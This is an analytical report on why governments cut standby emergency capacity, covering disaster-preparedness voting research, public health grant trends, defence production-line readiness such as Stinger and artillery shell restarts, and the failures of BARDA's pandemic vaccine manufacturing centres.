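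California has already begun to cut its stockpile funding again. It reduced funding for protective equipment by a third in 2023, according to Healthbeat's *As California taps pandemic stockpile for bird flu, officials keep close eye* (2024). The next year it planned to cut nearly $40 million over four years from a $175 million disaster stockpile budget, and it dropped funding for eight trailers meant to move supplies between warehouses. Some reduction was reasonable, since the state had decided it needed no more COVID-19 purchases. California now requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply of masks, gowns and other protective equipment, which moves part of the holding cost out of the state budget.

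## Why do governments cut capacity they may need later?

California cut its emergency stocks in 2011, bought masks in a rush in 2020 and began cutting again in 2023. Political scientists have mostly explained this pattern by what voters reward. Their evidence applies better to flood defences than to small expert offices, where the yearly budget process probably matters more than voters do. Some of the cuts may also have been justified.

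### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They matched the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties. They counted money paid after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, as relief, and spending on things such as flood control, hazard planning and firefighter training as preparedness. Their model compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings.

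Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

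Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million. It reduced damage in the following term by 0.105%, or $49.4 million:

damage avoided per dollar = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

Flood walls last longer than one term, so they keep preventing damage after the government that built them has left office. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of damage in total, after allowing for interest and wear.

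The uncertainty in the 0.105% alone gives the $15 estimate a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

More importantly, the $15 figure is weak evidence about the value of standby capacity such as a stockpile or a team of experts. Healy and Malhotra found no significant separate effect from training and planning, the parts of preparedness closest to standby capacity, and attributed the savings to other kinds of preparedness. Training may still save lives, which the damage data don't include.

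The voting result is also hard to interpret because voters rewarded only relief paid directly to people, not shared relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is shared, so voters may be responding to direct payments rather than preferring relief to preparedness. Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but their study measured votes rather than opinions. In a later summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

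### What voters say they want

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to prioritise preventing disasters and 20% preferred relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

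People may answer surveys more responsibly than they vote, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures solely about preparing for natural disasters. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of the measures on all subjects that legislatures put to voters in general elections. One more defeat would have erased the difference, but voters did often approve this spending when asked.

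The two studies are compatible if voters like preparedness but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents were told what each governor had done, but few real voters could say what their county received for flood planning. Politicians also seem to misread the public. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief based on a survey by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparedness.

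Publicity might therefore change the incentive. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency, FEMA, gave preparedness grants to 57 communities through a highly visible programme called Project Impact. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in the counties involved than elsewhere. They caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

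Voters are a less convincing explanation for cuts to small expert bodies. A president is unlikely to have expected a White House office of 18 people to decide the vote in any county. At most, voters' inattention allowed a president to close the office without losing support.

### Why rational voters might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which governments spend too little on prevention even though voters are fully rational. Voters in the model do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that the incumbent spends less on prevention than would be good for them, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

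An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of politicians would profit personally from a flood-wall contract and 80% are honest. The self-interested ones build a wall in 80% of their terms. The honest ones build in only 10%, because they expect to lose votes by it. When voters see a new wall, the chance that a self-interested politician built it is:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 67%

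The wall may be well worth its cost, but voters now see a 67% chance that the politician who built it is self-interested, up from 20%, so they have good reason to choose someone else. Honest politicians foresee this and seldom build, which is why building looks suspicious. If honest politicians built as often as self-interested ones, voters could learn nothing about a politician's motives from a new wall.

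Andrews, Delton and Kline tested part of this reasoning with a laboratory game in *Who Do You Trust?* (2023). One player, the leader, knew the cost of preventing a disaster and could exaggerate it when reporting it to the others, who decided how much to pay. When the rules let leaders profit from overpayment, the other players trusted them less and contributed less.

Evidence from outside the laboratory that voters punish prevention is weaker. The respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention, and they favoured governors who spent more on prevention. Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness had a slightly negative effect on votes, but they could not distinguish it from zero. If voters punish prevention, the penalty is probably small.

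The same problem may matter more between a legislature and its agencies. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* models a funder who can't tell whether an agency faces a serious or trivial problem, or whether the agency will spend the money on solving it. The funder can pay early and waste money on trivial problems, or hold back and pay for some disasters. Members of Congress were in a similar position when they had to decide how many masks the Strategic National Stockpile needed.

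Governments may also have a political reason to lose experts in particular. Clark and Patty (2020, *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*) point out that governments often have to give civil servants some control over policy to build and keep expertise. A government that wants that control back may accept less expertise, and with it a greater risk of handling a later disaster badly.

### Panic, neglect and the yearly budget

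Health-security specialists often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after a disaster and then let the money dwindle as memories fade. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, for example, the federal government began a larger effort to protect New Orleans from floods. According to Healy and Malhotra, the government postponed the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005.

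Public concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Some of the fall comes from counting one priority instead of two, and repairs may explain more of it. Gilens and colleagues found a smaller decline nationally. Between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 receded, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.0 points for relief.

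Most disasters don't set off the panic. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not significantly more preparedness money.

Federal grants to state and local health departments show how the cycle works in a budget. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, awards these Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants for planning, exercises and staff. The table combines figures from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness: Mobilizing State by State*, the government fact sheet *FY2013 PHEP Funding* and GAO. The last column is the total minus the one-off supplements.

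| Fiscal year | Total awarded ($ million) | One-off supplement ($ million) | Regular grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 918 | None listed | 918 |
| 2003 | 970 | 100 (smallpox) | 870 |
| 2004 | 850 | None listed | 850 |
| 2005 | 963 | 100 (influenza) | 863 |
| 2006 | 991 | 225 (influenza) | 766 |
| 2007 | 897 | 175 (influenza) | 722 |
| 2013 | 584 | None listed | 584 |
| 2024 | 654 | None listed | 654 |

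The largest total in the table is for 2006, when fear of bird flu led to a $225 million supplement. This obscured a $152 million fall in regular grants since 2002. A state can use a supplement to buy equipment, but it can't safely hire a permanent epidemiologist with money that may disappear the next year.

The 2024 grants were 29% smaller than those of 2002. Consumer prices rose about 74% over the same period, so the grants fell by about 59% in real terms. Some decline was reasonable if the early money paid for things that states needed to buy only once, such as laboratory equipment. That argument doesn't apply to salaries, which rise every year.

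Congress has since kept the programme's budget flat. It provided $735 million for fiscal year 2024, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025), a funding request from the advocacy group Trust for America's Health. This is more than the $654 million awarded, probably because CDC keeps part of the budget to run the programme. In the 2026 edition, the group reports the same $735 million for 2025 and 2026 and asks for $1 billion for 2027. That would still be well below the 2002 grants, which were worth about $1.6 billion in 2024 prices.

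Inflation can shrink a flat budget without anyone proposing a cut. At 3% a year, the budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Spending caps, like those that limited funding for the stockpile, make this harder to correct because any increase has to come from another programme. Standby capacity is hard to defend in that competition because its managers can only describe people who might need it someday, while the managers of a clinic can name the patients who would lose care.

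Health departments in every state regularly receive these grants, which probably helps explain why the programme has shrunk slowly instead of closing. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no comparable constituency in 1995.

### The case for cutting

Some cuts remove waste. In February 2026 GAO reported that CDC no longer formally coordinated its grants with those of ASPR, which runs a parallel programme for hospitals. From 2012 to 2018 the two agencies managed the grants jointly, visited states together and required many joint exercises, but they now rely on informal monthly meetings. Officials in six of the eight states and other jurisdictions that GAO consulted said better coordination of the two sets of requirements would help. Merging some exercises could save money without reducing preparedness.

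Governments may also cut one kind of capacity because their priorities have changed. US federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 one. But when Healy and Malhotra included a new grant programme for fire departments, mostly aimed at terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55. After the attacks of September 2001, a government could sensibly shift money towards terrorism. It could also overreact, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that the US may have spent too much on airline security. Cutting capacity that was built in an overreaction would correct a mistake.

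Organisations that nobody has needed for years also have a reason to look busy, because they must defend their budgets every year. They can do so by widening their work or describing the threat they prepare for as more urgent. The grant programmes' rules make it hard to tell whether this is happening. Over five years, each recipient of a public health grant must complete 103 activities, and hospital grants require another 80. CDC and ASPR check whether recipients complete these activities, but not whether they could handle an emergency. Some of this work is probably paperwork, but much of it is training and exercises, which prevent skills from fading.

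Hindsight makes cuts look worse than they were. Suppose a government closes 100 standby programmes, each with a 3% chance of being needed in any year. Within ten years, about 26 of them will have been needed (1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%). Even if all 100 closures were good decisions on the evidence available, critics could correctly point to about 26 cuts that were followed by a disaster, and few people would write about the rest.

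Famous cases are a poor guide to which cuts were reckless. People argue about the White House pandemic office and the missing masks because COVID-19 followed, and hardly anyone would remember either if the virus had never spread. A reckless cut can also turn out well. In the fourteen years between California's decision to stop maintaining its mobile hospitals and the end of 2025, no earthquake made them necessary, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

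### How to recognise a short-sighted cut

The best evidence of why a government cut capacity is what officials knew and wrote down beforehand. A careful decision would include estimates of how likely the need was, how much damage would follow without the capacity, and how long rebuilding would take. When the Obama administration asked for less stockpile money for 2013, it cited the "fiscal climate", which is a reason to save money but not evidence that the threat had shrunk.

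When officials say that a body duplicates others, the claim is easy to check after the body closes, because someone else should soon be doing its work. This argument held up poorly for OTA, since GAO did not publish a technology assessment until seven years after the closure.

Rebuilding after a disaster is weaker evidence that the original cut was a mistake, because a government that restores an office in a panic may be making its mistake then. If restoring the capacity costs far more than cutting it saved, at least one of the two decisions was probably bad.

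To judge governments' record as a whole, researchers would need a list of standby programmes drawn up before anyone knew which would be needed. They could then track the programmes that governments cut and the ones they kept. If governments choose well, the programmes they cut should be needed less often than the ones they kept, or matter less when they are needed. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

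CDC and ASPR have defined 19 abilities that health departments and hospitals should have, such as large-scale testing for a new germ. Health grant recipients had to rate themselves on each one every year until the agencies dropped the requirement from the 2024 grants to reduce paperwork. The agencies therefore lack even basic evidence of whether a smaller grant has left a state less prepared.

GAO recommended that they resume collecting this information, and the health department agreed. FEMA already requires a similar yearly report from the states it funds. But self-assessments can be too generous, as the 2019 test of the reserve cargo ships showed.

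## How do defence planners keep production lines able to surge?

Planners can measure a factory's readiness more easily than a health department's, because they can count the factory's monthly output. For most items with a budget of at least $5 million a year, the US Defense Department asks programme offices to report a minimum, an economical and a maximum production rate. These rates indicate how slowly a line can run in peacetime and how far it could speed up in a war.

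### How slow is too slow?

DoD's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017) defines the minimum sustaining rate as the rate needed to keep production lines open and maintain a base of responsive suppliers. Offices can instead report the quantity that avoids the start-up costs of a production break, or the smallest order the contractor will accept at a reasonable cost. The economical rate is the most efficient rate a plant can reach with one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The maximum rate is the most a contractor can make with existing or planned tools, using extra shifts if necessary.

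The minimum is much harder to pin down than the other two. Take an invented missile line with fixed costs of $120 million a year, such as rent, insurance and salaries, and a further $1 million in materials and labour for each missile:

cost per missile = $120 million ÷ missiles made in the year + $1 million

| Missiles a year | Cost per missile | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | $2 million | $240 million |
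| 86 | $2.4 million | $206 million |
| 20 | $7 million | $140 million |

Keeping the line open at 20 missiles a year costs $5 million more per missile than full-rate production, or $100 million more a year.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Industrial Capabilities Program (ICP)* (2011), an instruction from the agency that buys supplies for US forces, treats the minimum as a break-even point:

minimum sustaining rate = fixed cost ÷ (selling price − variable cost per unit)

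The hypothetical production line breaks even at 120 missiles a year if the government pays $2 million per missile, and at 20 a year if it pays $7 million. The minimum production rate therefore depends on the price the government will pay as well as on the factory's costs.

Worthington (1985), in *Determining Economic Production Rates*, quotes older Army planning guidance that set the minimum production rate at the lowest rate at which unit cost was no more than 20% above its one-shift level. For the invented line, that means 86 missiles a year. Worthington wrote the study because Army offices had struggled to report production rates for 17 weapon systems, apparently because they interpreted the terms differently.

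Governments also rely on manufacturers for the figures. *Achieve Stable and Economical Production Rates*, a set of training slides for US defence programme managers, warns that managers have limited ability to check industry's estimates. A contractor who wants larger orders has a reason to report a high minimum. The Defense Logistics Agency tells its analysts to ask for detailed cost records, but expects some companies to resist because the data are commercially sensitive.

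Shrinking the plant can lower the minimum. The agency's analysts look for machines left over from a period of higher demand, since these raise fixed costs. If the hypothetical line halved its fixed costs to $60 million, 20 missiles would cost $4 million each, and the yearly premium would fall from $100 million to $40 million. But a surge might need those surplus machines.

### Hot, warm and cold lines

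A hot line runs at or near its economical rate to fill ordinary orders. A warm line runs slowly or stands ready with its staff in place. A cold line has stopped, though its owner may have kept the equipment.

The Defense Logistics Agency can use a "bridge" contract to keep a line running through a gap between two large orders. If the gap has no clear end, the agency can spread its orders over a longer period so that the line keeps running, or pay only the fixed costs and take no goods. For the hypothetical line, paying only the fixed costs would save $20 million a year, but the government would get no missiles and the workers would get no practice.

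The agency's cheapest option, apart from doing nothing, is probably a "smart shutdown". The factory stops production but stores and maintains its tools, films its processes, stocks critical materials and records which people have the necessary skills. A smart shutdown would have preserved much of what the US nuclear weapons agency lost when it closed the Fogbank plant, but it would not have recorded the role of one impurity, because nobody knew about it.

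Before paying for any of this, Defense Logistics Agency analysts must look for substitutes, foreign suppliers and other customers. They should pay to keep a capability only if rebuilding it would take so long or cost so much that the military could not meet its needs. According to the instruction, very few capabilities disappear completely when a production line closes, because the same people and machines often make other products.

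A warm line can also produce more than anyone wants. The agency cannot normally buy goods beyond the military's approved wartime reserve. If that reserve were 200 missiles short, a line making 20 a year would fill it in ten years. The government would then have to pay the idle line's fixed costs or let it close. Products that expire avoid this problem. The agency has kept up the capacity to make nerve-agent injectors by buying a stock and replacing it as it ages.

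The agency's test of whether a warm line is worth its cost is too easy to pass. Analysts divide the benefits by the cost and look for a ratio of at least one. But they value the goods at what the agency paid for them, which brings the ratio to one before they add any other benefit. For the invented line, this values 20 missiles at $140 million. At the full-rate price they are worth $40 million, so readiness would have to be worth the other $100 million a year. The dispute over the Abrams tank line was also about whether readiness justifies that kind of premium.

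### The smallest supplier

The break-even formula can give too low an answer because it uses the main contractor's costs. Suppose a small firm makes one specialised part for each missile. It has fixed costs of $4 million a year and earns $100,000 on each part after production costs, so it needs 40 orders a year to break even. At 20 missiles a year, the missile line would cover its own costs at the $7 million price, but the small firm would lose $2 million a year and might close.

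The true minimum is then 40 a year, unless the government buys parts in advance or pays the firm $2 million a year, which is little compared with the $100 million premium for the main line. Small specialised suppliers are more likely to set the minimum than large ones with other customers.

### What does a production break cost?

Sometimes planners let a production line stop and need to estimate the cost of restarting it. Legal rules can force a stop even when everyone expects to need the product again. Miller (2019) explains in *A Second Generation Upgrade to Anderlohr's Retrograde Method for Broken Learning* that US agencies may use appropriated money only for needs that arise while the money is available. So a production break may be unavoidable if a factory produces faster than the military can put its products into use and can't slow down enough.

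The usual way to price a break comes from *What Production Breaks Cost*, a 1969 article by George Anderlohr, as Gillespie and Hamilton (2011), in *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method*, explain. Anderlohr divided a factory's learning into five elements. The estimator judges how much of each the break has destroyed, gives each a weight, and adds up the results. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* works through an example for a six-month break:

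| Element | How the line loses learning | Weight | Share lost | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Workers forget procedures or leave | 30% | 51% | 15.3% |
| Supervision | Supervisors leave or lose familiarity with the job | 20% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Continuity of production | The layout and flow of work have to be set up again | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Tooling | Tools wear out, break or go missing | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
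| Methods | The plant changes its procedures | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Total | | 100% | | 30.9% |

The second step expresses lost learning in labour hours. On an 85% learning curve, each doubling of the number built cuts the labour per unit by 15%. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the hundredth takes about 34, so learning has cut the labour per unit by about 66 hours.

Now suppose a long break destroys 60% of that learning. The factory loses about 40 of the 66 hours it had saved, and the next unit takes about 74 hours:

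34 + (0.60 × 66) ≈ 74

The fourth unit on the original curve took about 72 hours. The estimator therefore treats the first unit after the break as roughly unit 4 and follows the same curve down from there. The first ten units after the break take about 617 hours in total, compared with 335 if production had continued.

The percentage applies to the hours saved, so a loss that looks modest can add many hours to the next unit. A 30.9% loss on the same line would raise the next unit from 34 hours to about 54, an increase of 60%. Benkard's estimates of organisational forgetting at Lockheed imply an increase of about 17% after six months without production. The gap shows how much the answer depends on the estimator's judgement. It doesn't show that either estimate is wrong, because GAO's percentages are an illustration.

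The method also assumes that a restarted line improves at its original pace. It may improve faster if experienced staff help to set it up, and Miller describes analysts who assume that it catches up with its old performance after a certain number of units. If a different contractor takes over, improvement could speed up or slow down. Because the five elements all concern the factory, the method leaves out closed suppliers and parts that nobody makes any more.

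### Restarting the Stinger

Missing parts were the first obstacle when the United States needed more Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles for use against low-flying aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington promised Ukraine 1,400 Stingers from its own stocks. The Pentagon had not bought a new one in about 18 years, according to Janes (2022).

SpaceWar reports that Raytheon had stopped making Stingers before the Pentagon placed a $340 million order for a foreign customer in the summer of 2021. Because of that order, Raytheon was already restarting the line when the war began. But it had very little material to build with, and some electronic components were no longer on sale, so its engineers had to redesign circuits in the missile and its seeker, the part that finds the target.

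Know-how was scarce too. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) reports that Raytheon brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new workers, who used blueprints from the late 1970s. Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, expected it to take about 30 months for Stingers to start coming off the line, largely because the company had to set up the factory and train staff. The Army ordered 1,700 Stingers in May 2022, and the Pentagon expected delivery in 2026.

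Even a working line would need years to fill that order for 1,700 missiles. Selinger, in *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, reports a plan to reach 60 missiles a month, which implies a rate of about 40 at the time. The order would take three and a half years at 40 a month and more than two years at 60.

The foreign order restarted the line months before the war, probably by luck, since nobody had placed it to prepare for a surge in American demand. Raytheon (2026) has since announced plans to double production with European companies. The plans include a German firm making the guidance section and a final assembly line in the Netherlands.

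### Shells from a line that never stopped

The United States was still making 155 mm artillery shells before the invasion of Ukraine, at a rate of about 14,000 a month. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025. By March 2026 it was making 36,000, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described by Vandiver (2026). The Army had spent $4.5 billion on production since February 2022.

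This was a much better start than the Stinger line had, and production rose about two and a half times in four years, but that was still slow relative to the need. The United States gave Ukraine more than 3 million shells. Even if none were fired in the meantime, replacing 3 million would take about 18 years at the pre-war rate, seven years at the March 2026 rate and two and a half years at the target rate.

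The main bottleneck in US 155-mm shell production is the metal shell body. One factory forges the body and another packs it with explosive (Peck, 2026, *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*). A new $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to forge 30,000 bodies a month, but by March 2026 it had made none that met the specifications.

The Mesquite plant failed partly because the Army tried to save time. Its contractor, General Dynamics, adapted available equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the longer and heavier M795. Officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be faster than ordering new equipment, and called it a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity" (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). The company has since agreed to invest more of its own money to complete the project.

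Without Mesquite, the Army expects its three other plants to be able to forge 71,000 shell bodies a month. It expects to have the capacity to pack 140,000 shells a month by the end of 2027, about twice as many as those three plants could supply. More packing capacity will not raise output until forging capacity catches up. In August 2025 the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex at its Iowa ammunition plant (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

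### The British submarine gap

Submarine builders need steady orders even more than shell factories do, because they build few boats and each takes years. Britain's only yard for nuclear submarines, at Barrow-in-Furness, launched the last of its Vanguard-class missile submarines in 1998. It didn't begin assembling HMS Astute, the first of a new class of attack submarines, until 2001. The yard had launched the last of the previous attack class in 1991, so the gap between attack submarines was even longer.

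Many experienced designers and builders left during these years. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence renegotiated the contract and the yard brought in help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. Astute entered service in 2010, about five years late, and the first three boats of the class cost over £1 billion more than planned.

The gap was only one cause of the overrun. John Schank and colleagues at RAND, in *Learning from Experience* (2011), also blame the ministry for cutting its own technical staff and handing much of the responsibility for the design to the contractor. The yard was using new computer design tools as well. The overrun therefore can't be used to estimate what a production break costs. But the case shows that a buyer needs to keep its own technical experts, because a government without them may not notice when its contractor is in difficulty.

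### The missile shortages of 2026

Four days into the 2026 US conflict with Iran, *DOD Aims To Reassure On Munitions Concerns While Calling For More* (Everstine, 2026) reported exceptionally high US use of long-range missiles and air defences. By August, the Army's missile stockpile was dwindling and could take years to rebuild, according to *U.S. missile stockpiles dwindle. And, FDA weighs approval of flu shots* (Melton, 2026).

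The industry had not prepared for demand on this scale. The defence analyst Mark Cancian told Federal News Network (2026) that after the Cold War planners expected short regional wars and saw no need for large stocks. They organised factories to produce efficiently at peacetime rates, and other spending tended to take priority over munitions. A plant sized this way costs little to hold because it has few idle machines, but that also leaves it little room to surge.

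Orders have risen much faster than factories can grow. The Pentagon requested 341 PAC-3 MSEs, Patriot interceptors that shoot down missiles and aircraft, for fiscal year 2026 and 3,203 for 2027 (CSIS, *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*). Lockheed Martin expected to make just over 600 in 2025 for American and foreign customers combined (*Accelerating Production to Meet Growing Demand*, 2025). The 2027 request equals about five years of output at that rate.

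Defence planners use long-term agreements to try to persuade companies to expand, because a manufacturer that builds a new line for one large order may have nothing to make on it two years later. In January 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements with Lockheed Martin and Raytheon's parent company, RTX, to expand missile and interceptor production. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that more orders alone will not overcome shortages of workers, suppliers and factory space, and that how the government commits its money also matters.

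Companies have good reason to want such a commitment, because funding can change sharply within a few years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*, Air Force missile funding rose from $2.6 billion in 2020 to $6.0 billion in 2024, fell to $3.7 billion in 2026, and is due to reach $11.4 billion in 2027. About $4.6 billion of the 2027 figure depends on a separate spending bill.

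A framework agreement reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because continued progress still depends on Congress providing enough money, as CSIS notes. GAO also found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

### What a warm line doesn't provide

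A warm line can't speed up without more materials. The U.S. Army's *US Army awards key contracts to further enhance 155mm artillery production capacity* shows that, to increase shell production, the Army had to pay separately for more capacity to make HF-1, a steel that breaks into fragments. Buying materials in advance can shorten the wait for them. Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain* describes a plan for the Javelin anti-tank missile that would keep delivery times for essential parts under a year and hold stocks of explosive and high-value items in case suppliers fall behind.

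The line also doesn't employ enough people for a surge. If the invented missile line needs workers in proportion to its output, then at 20 missiles a year it employs only a sixth of the production staff it would need for 120. To reach full output, it would have to hire and train five newcomers for every existing worker. The existing workers would have to spend some of their time teaching, just when the government most wanted them to produce. A government that pays for spare machines but doesn't plan for staff therefore gets much less surge capacity than the maximum production rate suggests.

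The design can also become outdated. Kremer said that automating Stinger production would mean redesigning the whole seeker, and the new version would need a lengthy certification. In 2023 workers were still fitting the nose cone by hand, as they had four decades earlier. A low-rate order for the same missile would have preserved that skill but would not necessarily have paid anyone to replace the obsolete electronics. Engineers can update the design between crises, when a delay matters less, but the government has to include their time in the holding cost.

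## Did paying vaccine factories to stay ready work?

The US health department also wanted factories that could increase production quickly, to make vaccine in a pandemic. In 2012 it began paying for three. They failed when COVID-19 came, and one plant in Baltimore made more than 500 million doses that nobody could use. But this was a poor test of paying factories to stay ready, because before 2020 the department paid for buildings, equipment and training but very little production.

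### Three centres with little to make

The programme was a response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, when most of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of the health department that funds emergency drugs and vaccines, signed contracts for three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore and Texas A&M University ran another in College Station. The third, in Holly Springs, North Carolina, belonged to Novartis and later to CSL Seqirus.

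The contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses of influenza vaccine within four months of a pandemic, according to a 2023 GAO review. Between pandemics, the centres were supposed to help other companies develop emergency medicines. They could also take commercial work, as long as they gave the space back when the government asked.

BARDA spent about $400 million on construction, equipment and training, and the operators added about $205 million. Officials from BARDA and one of the centres estimated that keeping a plant ready would then cost $30 million to $60 million a year, or $90 million to $180 million for all three. Before the pandemic, BARDA spent about $4 million a year on orders, between 2% and 4% of the estimated cost for all three. It placed six orders in total, mostly for small batches such as trial supplies of Ebola and Zika vaccines. Holly Springs never received an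 order and left the programme by mutual agreement in 2018.

That year, reviewers from BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. A similar Florida plant funded by the Defense Department was using 38%, which the reviewers also considered far too low.

BARDA had expected other drug companies to fill the gap. The companies were reluctant, partly because the centres had no record of making approved products and partly because the government might push them out in an emergency. Reserving the space for emergencies therefore helped deter the companies whose work would have kept the staff in practice.

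BARDA also tried to get money for upkeep, but the health department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 did not include it. Officials told GAO that they avoided formally declaring the centres ready because that would have required BARDA to pay fees it could not afford.

### What went wrong at Bayview

Emergent's Baltimore plant, known as Bayview, had quality problems before the pandemic. In June 2020 its head of manufacturing, Sean Kirk, wrote to a colleague that he had been warning senior executives about them "for a few years". The email appears in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic House staff for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

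Federal officials knew about the problems too. In April 2020 BARDA found "substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules. The FDA inspected it the same month and found untrained employees and poor safeguards against contamination. On 24 May the health department nevertheless awarded Emergent a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve space at Bayview and two other sites. Emergent then agreed to make COVID-19 vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca.

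The department paid Emergent a reservation fee of $27 million a month, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). That was nearly as much as the lower estimate for keeping a centre ready for a year. The fee counted towards the cost of any batches Emergent made for the government, but Emergent earned it even if it made none. Its finance chief told investors that reserving the space cost the company very little. The contract required Emergent to keep the plant up to federal standards, but the department kept paying while successive audits found that the plant didn't meet them.

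Emergent began production in late July 2020. By the end of November, microbes had ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and a team from AstraZeneca blamed poor cleaning. In December, Emergent lost about 30 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In March 2021, tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's. The government halted production in April, and Emergent restarted in August, making only the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

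In a later press release, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) raised the total number of doses lost from about 390 million to 525 million. The table combines figures from the press release and the staff report.

| When Emergent made the vaccine | What happened to it | Doses (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 halt | Destroyed for quality failures | 240 |
| Before the April 2021 halt | Expired in quarantine | 60 |
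| Before the April 2021 halt | Released by the FDA | 180 |
| After the August 2021 restart | Rejected or abandoned during production | 90 |
| After the August 2021 restart | Held for testing, then found unusable | 135 |

Only about a quarter of the 705 million doses were released. The health department ended Emergent's contract in November 2021, and Johnson & Johnson moved to end its own contract with Emergent in 2022. The subcommittee puts federal payments under the contract at $330 million. GAO lists $506 million for Emergent's pandemic order, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

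BARDA paid $272 million to reserve space at Texas A&M that other companies used for two COVID-19 vaccine candidates. BARDA's auditors found inconsistent record-keeping at the university's main subcontractor. GAO concluded that none of the centres could reliably make vaccine for the whole country.

### Factories that make influenza vaccine every year

Influenza vaccine makers have a steadier business because they sell a new vaccine each year. The government pays them to be able to make more than the season requires, and at any time of year.

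One obstacle to staying ready was that manufacturers grew the vaccine in chicken eggs, which suppliers provided only in the months when factories made seasonal vaccine. In 2004 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began paying the manufacturer Sanofi Pasteur to keep a supply all year. HHS's *BARDA Funds Year-Round Egg Supply for Pandemic Flu Vaccine* (2010) reports that the contract provided eggs for the 2009 pandemic when they would otherwise have been scarce. The contract also paid for extra eggs, which let Sanofi open a second production line. The 2010 renewal cost $57 million over three years, or $19 million a year.

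The department had also paid to refit factories. This doubled capacity at two manufacturers, according to GAO's *H1N1 Pandemic Lessons*, and let them start on pandemic vaccine before finishing the seasonal vaccine.

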